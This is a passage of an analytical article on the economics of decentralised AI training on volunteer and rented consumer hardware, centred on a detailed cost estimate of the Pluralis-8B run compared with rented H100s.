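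The arrangement's advantage over tokens is that the payments come from customers. Contributors earn their pay if the model is good, and any loss from a bad model falls on people who chose to take the risk.

### Lending for nothing

SETI@home and Folding@home did not pay contributors, and forty volunteers trained a Bengali language model for free because they wanted one to exist. Unpaid volunteers are the cheapest source of computing for an operator, but their willingness to help depends on the cause. People who gladly contribute to protein research may be less willing to help train a start-up's chatbot.

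Early contributor numbers are hard to interpret. CrowdGPT, a volunteer project that drew attention in December 2026, displayed 8 contributors shortly before a surge of users crashed its server. Eight is too few to train anything of interest. The surge suggests that many more people were curious, but we don't know how many of them would have left a computer running for a month. Running a 4090 PC day and night for that long adds about $73 to the electricity bill.

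### How much hardware has joined so far

The table uses spec-sheet speeds to convert several networks and one claim into an equivalent number of H100s. The figures for Salad, which rents out home gaming cards, and Darkbloom are upper limits, because the first assumes that every card is a 4090 and the second uses the highest speed claimed for a comparable laptop.

| Source of computing | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s |
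|---|---|---|
| Darkbloom, 1,000 Macs, September 2026 | up to 0.03 | up to 27 |
| Folding@home at its peak, April 2020 | 2.43 | 2,500 |
| Salad, 60,000 cards a day, 2026 | up to 9.9 | up to 10,000 |
| Popular claim about a quarter of US home PCs | 1.25 to 2.5 | 1,300 to 2,500 |
| Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre, late 2025 | 300 | 300,000 |

Darkbloom's 1,000 Macs are about one in 100,000 of the Apple machines that it counts as suitable on its home page. Memory partly limits its supply, because Darkbloom requires at least 36 gigabytes to run a model, more than most Macs have.

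At its peak, Folding@home was faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI. The peak came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were at home and protein simulations could plausibly help against the virus. These conditions gave it about as much goodwill as any project can expect.

### A quarter of America's home PCs

A quarter of the home PCs in the United States would fall far short of a leading AI laboratory, contrary to the claim in the table. The claim's own upper estimate for those PCs, 2.5 exaFLOP/s, is the speed of about 2,500 H100s. That is less than 1% of the computing power at the New Carlisle site, and a leading laboratory uses several such sites.

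The total is also too low for the number of machines. If a quarter of US home PCs is 25 million machines, each contributes only 0.05 to 0.1 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of what an ordinary eight-core processor can do. At 1.15 TFLOP/s each, the 25 million PCs would reach 29 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to 29,000 H100s. They would also draw about 3.75 gigawatts, roughly 90 times as much as the H100s with their cooling and servers.

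The total depends mostly on how many of the PCs contain a fast graphics card. If one in twenty had a 4090, those 1.25 million cards alone would supply 207 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 209,000 H100s, and the other 24 million machines would add little. So ordinary home computers cannot match a leading laboratory, but a million or so of the best gaming PCs could approach the raw speed of one large data centre. That is about 20 times as many cards as Salad, which pays the cards' owners, has on a typical day.

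### Can supply reach the largest runs?

Epoch AI used Folding@home as one guide to how large a volunteer training network could become. At its peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, Folding@home would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the compute used for GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model. This estimate assumes that volunteers maintain the peak speed throughout and that slow connections don't reduce training speed. At a tenth of that speed, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times what Covenant-72B used.

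Bitcoin is a much larger example of people buying hardware to earn a token. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings that secure the currency at about $30 billion, which would buy a data centre of around a gigawatt, capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin chips can't train neural networks, but the comparison shows how much hardware people will build to earn a valuable token. It is weak evidence about idle home computers, because Bitcoin miners mostly buy specialised machines and run them in warehouses where electricity is cheap. If a training token succeeded on the same scale, people would probably build warehouses to earn it too.

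From these cases, Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralised training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest centralised runs grew about fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely within the decade because the hardware would run out first.

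The growth rate is somewhat suspect because it starts from very small experiments. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so another twentyfold increase would mean a run of about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³, which is within the 2025 range. Epoch AI's estimate of Templar's speed, 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, also looks too high. The number of tokens that Covenant-72B's participants processed per round implies a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶, a thirteenth of that.

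The target may be closer than Epoch AI assumed, however. Epoch AI compared the volunteer runs with models such as Grok 4, which it believed had used about 1,000 times as much compute. In December 2026 Anthropic stated, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. Most of those models therefore used at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. With networks growing 20-fold a year and the largest runs 5-fold, a 200-fold gap would close in just under four years.

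Anthropic attributes most of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms, and a volunteer network has no access to those that companies keep secret, so it could do as many operations as a company and still train a worse model. To do 10²⁶ useful operations in 100 days, it would also need about 700,000 RTX 4090s running day and night at a tenth of their spec-sheet speed, or 2.1 million that are free for eight hours a night.

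## The full cost of one training run on contributed hardware

The best-documented public training run on consumer graphics cards is that of Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis Research trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Nobody has published its cost, but the technical report is detailed enough to estimate it. By that estimate, the run cost more than the same training would have on rented H100s. It would probably have cost more even if the contributors' machines had been free, mainly because Pluralis's own machines supplied more than half of the computing power.

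### Who took part

Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributed machines, run by 176 people or organisations. To join, a machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis admitted only about 60 machines at a time, which limited the run more than any lack of interest did. Machines at 612 internet addresses asked to join, machines at 208 of those addresses were admitted at least once, and the median wait was 5.8 hours.

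A little over half of the contributed machines had gaming cards. The rest had professional cards such as Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. During the run, the RTX 4090's share of the machines online fell from about 32% in late May to 9% in late June, while the combined share of the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000 rose from 46% to 58%.

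The median of 504 gigabytes of main memory suggests that many of the contributed machines were hosted servers rather than idle home computers. Avraham and colleagues don't say where the machines were, but this is consistent with Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which describes its runs as a mixture of home GPUs, cloud machines and small operators on GPU marketplaces. The difference affects the total cost, because a hosted server costs its owner far more than household electricity.

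Pluralis also ran 44 GPU machines of its own for most of the run, and 56 in the first days, before outside contributors could join. Its cards in the first and last stages averaged 504 TFLOP/s each, which is the listed speed of an RTX PRO 6000. If its other machines had the same card, Pluralis supplied 56% of the pooled speed and the contributors 44%. Another 745 trainer processes passed data between stages.

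### What the pool achieved

The table gives figures for steps 20,000 to 30,000, when the run was at its fastest.

| | First stage | Five middle stages | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layers | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Pluralis's cards | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Contributors' cards | 0 | about 60 | 0 |
| Spec-sheet speed (TFLOP/s) | 4,030 | 27,658 | 8,061 |
| Utilisation | 39% | 19 to 22% | 36% |

The 105 machines had a combined spec-sheet speed of 39,749 TFLOP/s, equal to 40 H100s. The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second at an overall utilisation of 24%. On its dashboard, Pluralis compares this with a published test in which a server with eight H100s trained Meta's Llama 3 8B. The server reached 40% utilisation and processed 6.74 tokens a second for each TFLOP/s of spec-sheet speed. Pluralis-8B averaged about 4.2, or 63% of the server's rate. At that server's rate, 25 H100s would have matched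 the throughput of the 105 machines.

The server trained a different model, but the comparison is close to fair because the two models needed similar numbers of operations per token. Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10²² operations for 500 billion tokens, or about 62 billion per token, and the Llama figures imply about 59 billion. The comparison slightly favours the H100s, because a single server avoids the delays between servers in a larger cluster.

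Slow home connections explain only part of the gap. In an early snapshot of the dashboard, when Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power, the run processed 4.27 tokens a second per TFLOP/s. Adding the contributors barely changed that figure. The division into stages, the trainers between them and the spare capacity in the middle stages probably reduced efficiency as much as the contributors' connections did.

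### How much the model learned

The training loss ended at 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compare it with a reference run on an ordinary cluster, which reached a slightly lower loss over its 27,000 steps. The reference used the same compressed activations and sparse averaging as Pluralis-8B, so the comparison isolates the effect of unequal machines, failed averaging and departures. It doesn't measure how much compression and sparse averaging worsen the result compared with ordinary training, and no published run measures that for a model of this size.

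Even a small gap in loss wastes substantial compute. By the rule used earlier, making up for a loss r times as high takes about r²¹ times the compute. A loss that is 0.5% too high, or 0.012 on a loss of 2.41, is barely visible on most loss charts but wastes about 10% of the run.

### The same tokens on rented H100s

At 6.74 tokens a second per TFLOP/s, one H100 trains on about 6,670 tokens a second, so 500 billion tokens take about 20,800 H100-hours. Dividing the run's 3.08 × 10²² operations by an H100's speed at 40% utilisation gives 21,600 hours, so both routes lead to roughly 21,000. (Pluralis's website lists 531.8 billion tokens for the run rather than 500 billion, which would add 6%.)

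In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud provider Massed Compute listed H100s at $2.73 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*). The run would have cost about $57,000 at the transaction price and $74,000 at the median advertised price. The sums below use $57,000 because it is based on what customers were paying.

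Newer chips would not have been cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B200 rental price of $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the same work would cost about $87,000. A company that owned its H100s and paid $0.93 an hour for hardware and electricity would spend about $19,000 on it.

### The contributors' machines

About 61 contributors were online for 34 days, or roughly 50,000 machine-hours. The table gives the average mix of cards over that period and what each card would cost to rent.

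| Card | Share of machines online | Rated power (W) | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 20% | 450 | $0.30 |
| RTX 5090 | 24% | 575 | $0.45 |
| L40S | 32% | 350 | $0.97 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 4% | 300 | $0.97 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 20% | 600 | $1.42 |
| Average | | 472 | $0.80 |

The rental prices for the gaming cards are io.net's rate for the 4090 and the middle of Vast.ai's range for the 5090. The L40S price comes from Mills, and the RTX 6000 Ada, which is about as fast, is assumed to cost the same. The RTX PRO 6000 price is the typical listing in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

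1. With a quarter added for the rest of the computer, the average machine draws 0.59 kilowatts. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $0.11 an hour, or $5,300 for the whole run.
2. At marketplace rents, the same 50,000 hours cost about $40,000.

The first figure is a little high, because the contributors' cards were busy less than half the time and a waiting card draws less power. The second could be lower for someone who looks for the cheapest offers. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an L40S for as little as $0.20 and a 4090 for as little as $0.06. But $0.06 is less than the electricity costs at the American household rate, so there can't be many such offers.

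Pluralis argues that using an idle 4090 adds no cost beyond electricity, but 4090s supplied only about a fifth of the contributed hours. A contributor with an L40S in a hosted server gave up something closer to the marketplace price.

### What Pluralis itself would have paid

Pluralis's own cards ran for about 44,000 hours. That would cost about $62,000 at $1.42 an hour, or $96,000 at Massed Compute's price of $2.19. Pluralis may have paid less, since its software can run on machines that a provider may take back at short notice, and the cheapest listings on overfeed.news start at about $0.80. But $62,000 would rent 22,800 H100-hours, more than enough to train the whole model without any contributors.

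An RTX PRO 6000 is no cheaper than an H100 for the same computing speed. At $1.42 an hour, it costs $2.82 an hour per 1,000 TFLOP/s, while an H100 at $2.74 an hour costs $2.77.

The trainers need only processors and memory. Avraham and colleagues don't give the trainers' size, but if each uses one virtual processor at 2 cents an hour, 745 of them running for 40 days cost about $14,000. Saving a copy of the model and the training algorithm's records every 500 steps produces about 12 terabytes, which costs around $300 to store for a month.

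Traffic could be a much bigger expense. For each passage that a contributor processes in a stage, a trainer sends the contributor three blocks of compressed activations or gradients, each about 0.84 megabytes. The run had 122 million passages and five middle stages. Contributors handled about 40% of the passages in those stages (estimated below), so the trainers sent them about 610 terabytes. Averaging adds about 30 terabytes, and the files that newcomers download add another 7. At Amazon's 5 cents per gigabyte, the total is about $33,000. Some hosts don't charge by the gigabyte, so the table shows the totals with and without traffic.

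| | Contributors' cards at the price of electricity | Contributors' cards at marketplace rent |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' cards | $5,300 | $40,000 |
| Pluralis's cards | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Trainers | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Storage | $300 | $300 |
| Total without traffic | $82,000 | $116,000 |
| Total with traffic | $115,000 | $149,000 |
| Same tokens on rented H100s | $57,000 | $57,000 |

No row includes staff costs. These would add to the cost of either kind of run, but probably more to a run that has to screen strangers' machines and watch for failures.

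The cheapest version of the contributed run would cost the same as the data-centre run if an H100 rented for about $3.90 an hour. If the contributors' cards are priced at marketplace rents, the break-even rent rises to $5.60. The $3.90 figure is only a little above October's median advertised price, and EconoTimes reports that H100 rents were rising again in late November. The conclusion that the contributed run cost more is therefore fairly safe for a customer who pays transaction prices, but less so for one who can't get them.

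### The break-even price of a contributed hour

Pluralis was testing a system and deliberately kept spare machines, so the total is little guide to whether the contributors' part was worthwhile. Its value depends on how much work they did.

Each contributor completed about 80 batches a minute on average, and a batch in the middle stages held about 1.1 passages. At 170,000 tokens a second, each stage had to process about 2,500 passages a minute. Twelve contributors in a stage therefore did about 40% of its work, and Pluralis's four cards did the rest. The middle stages hold 20 of the model's 32 layers, so contributors did about a quarter of all the arithmetic.

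This figure is rough because the average of 80 includes the hours newcomers spent catching up and counts a machine that stayed a day as heavily as one that stayed a month. If contributors had worked in proportion to their cards' speed, their share would have been about a third.

If contributed hardware did a quarter of the run, its work was worth 5,200 H100-hours, or about $14,000. That comes to $0.29 for each of the 50,000 contributed hours, or about $0.38 if the share was a third. Renting H100s would have been cheaper for Pluralis than paying more than this. The rate is well above the $0.11 an hour that electricity costs and well below the average rent of $0.80. It leaves nothing for the trainers, whose $14,000 cost would use up the entire value of the contributed work.

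Learning efficiency and checking lower the break-even price, but not in the same way. Checking uses up only contributors' work. A loss of learning efficiency spreads to the whole run, because Pluralis's cards average their parameters with the contributors' and end up with a worse model too. If contributors do a quarter of the arithmetic, then:

break-even pay = $1.14 × (s × (0.75 + 0.25 × v) − 0.75)

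The $1.14 is the $57,000 H100 bill divided by 50,000 contributed hours. The 0.75 subtracted at the end is the part of the training that Pluralis's cards would have done anyway, assuming they would have lost nothing by working alone.

| Learning efficiency, s | No checking (v = 1) | Loss scoring (v = 0.74) | Every job twice (v = 0.5) | Verde on an A100 (v = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.29 | $0.21 | $0.14 | $0.09 |
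| 0.9 | $0.17 | $0.10 | $0.04 | below zero |
| 0.8 | $0.06 | below zero | below zero | below zero |

Only four of the twelve cases cover the contributors' electricity. Pluralis-8B is in the first column, since its run checked machines rather than their work. Its row is unknown because the reference run also used the compression and sparse averaging. A fall in learning efficiency from 1 to 0.9 wastes about $5,700 of training, more than the contributors' whole electricity bill. An operator whose contributors supply a small share of the computing should therefore worry more about their effect on the model than about their pay.

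### A leaner version of the run

The obvious way to save money is to have contributors do more of the computing. If Pluralis kept its 24 cards for the first and last stages and left the middle stages entirely to contributors, each middle stage would need about 28 contributors at the pace of this run, or 140 in all.

- Pluralis's 24 cards would cost about $33,000 over 40 days.
- The contributors' electricity would cost about $14,000.

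The total is $47,000, about 18% less than the cost of the H100s. This assumes that nobody has to pay for trainers, which is plausible. Pluralis's next run, which trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, sent activations directly from machine to machine instead of through central trainers. This would also move much of the traffic to contributors' own connections. Someone would still have to run reliable machines to do the averaging, but those machines wouldn't need GPUs.

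An 18% saving disappears if learning efficiency falls below about 0.83. The leaner run would have 28 copies of each middle stage, compared with 16 in the real run. In the DiLoCo experiments, just eight copies reduced the learning efficiency of models with a few billion parameters by 20 to 33%. Sparse averaging may do better, but nobody has compared it with ordinary training at this scale. At marketplace rents, the leaner run would cost about $142,000, two and a half times as much as the H100s, so it makes sense only with cards that would otherwise sit idle.

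Contributors might eventually take over the first stage as well. Avraham and colleagues found that their compressed design makes the first stage about as light as a middle stage. The last stage is harder to hand over to contributors, because it computes the loss and is the heaviest part of the pipeline.

### The same run on laptops and ordinary processors

No laptop met the entry requirements, but the table treats laptops as if they had. It divides the run's 3.08 × 10²² operations by each machine's speed, assuming the 20% utilisation of the middle stages, which is generous for a laptop on home Wi-Fi.

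| | Laptop, highest claimed speed | Laptop, graphics cores only | Eight-core desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-sheet speed (TFLOP/s) | 27 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Machine-hours | 1.6 million | 6.1 million | 37 million |
| Electricity | $14,000 | $55,000 | $1 million |
| Machines needed, 8 hours a night for 40 nights | 5,000 | 19,000 | 116,000 |

Desktop processors are far too expensive, at about 18 times the price of the H100s in electricity alone. Whether laptops are too expensive depends on their real training speed, and 7 TFLOP/s is the more believable figure.

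The table also leaves out Agora's seven-hour catch-up, which would more than double the electricity a laptop uses per useful operation. If laptops did only the middle stages and Pluralis kept its 24 cards for the others, the total cost would be about $53,000 at the highest claimed speed, roughly the same as the H100s, and $111,000 at the lower speed, about twice the cost of the H100s.

Both totals are based on the assumption that training on laptops takes no more compute than training in a data centre, which is very unlikely. Training a middle stage takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, more than a typical laptop has free, so each middle stage would have to be split into at least two smaller ones. Even at the highest claimed speed, training the middle stages in 40 days would require about 1,000 laptops doing useful work at any moment, which is about 100 copies of each smaller stage. With around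 100 copies, the small models tested with standard DiLoCo needed many times the compute of ordinary training.

In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Macs generate the answers for reinforcement learning, which often takes over 90% of a run's time, while a data-centre GPU computes the gradients. Although Pluralis has done more than any other company to put training on contributed hardware, it does not compute gradients on the Macs here, which is consistent with the calculations above.

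### Projects that publish their costs

The technical report for Pluralis-8B measures efficiency in tokens per TFLOP and gives no dollar figure, so readers have to work out the cost themselves. Allen and colleagues write in their survey of cryptocurrency and AI that demonstrations of decentralised training "do not typically report total cost metrics". Snewin's account of Node0, the 2025 run with 303 active participants and 36 billion tokens, gives no cost either.

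Allen and colleagues also warn that the low price per GPU-hour usually advertised can mislead, and recommend measuring how much training a dollar buys. For example, the average card contributed to Pluralis-8B rents for less than a third of the price of an H100. But by the estimates above, a dollar bought about 8.8 million tokens of training on rented H100s, compared with 6.1 million on Pluralis-8B if the contributors' cards are priced at the cost of their electricity, and 4.3 million if they are priced at marketplace rents.

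Covenant-72B's participants used more expensive hardware. By a similar estimate, based on the reported number of tokens per round, the run needed at least 263,000 B200-hours, while a data centre at 40% utilisation would have needed about 147,000. At the late-November rent of $9.52 per B200-hour, the run would have cost at least $2.5 million, compared with about $1.4 million in a data centre, though the participants trained earlier and may have paid less. The team has acknowledged the cost pressure. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that the token's price and the cost of B200s left participants little room to optimise, and that performance stopped improving compared with smaller runs.

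One small project does publish its total cost. Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* reports spending $180 to $260 to train a 2.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 5.4 billion tokens. The contributors took turns, each training the model on one GPU before passing it to the next, and a public ledger records who trained what. This avoids nearly every loss in the cost equation, since no machine waits for another and there is only one copy of the model. But it is too slow for large models. Training Pluralis-8B this way, on one H100 at a time, would take about two years and five months.
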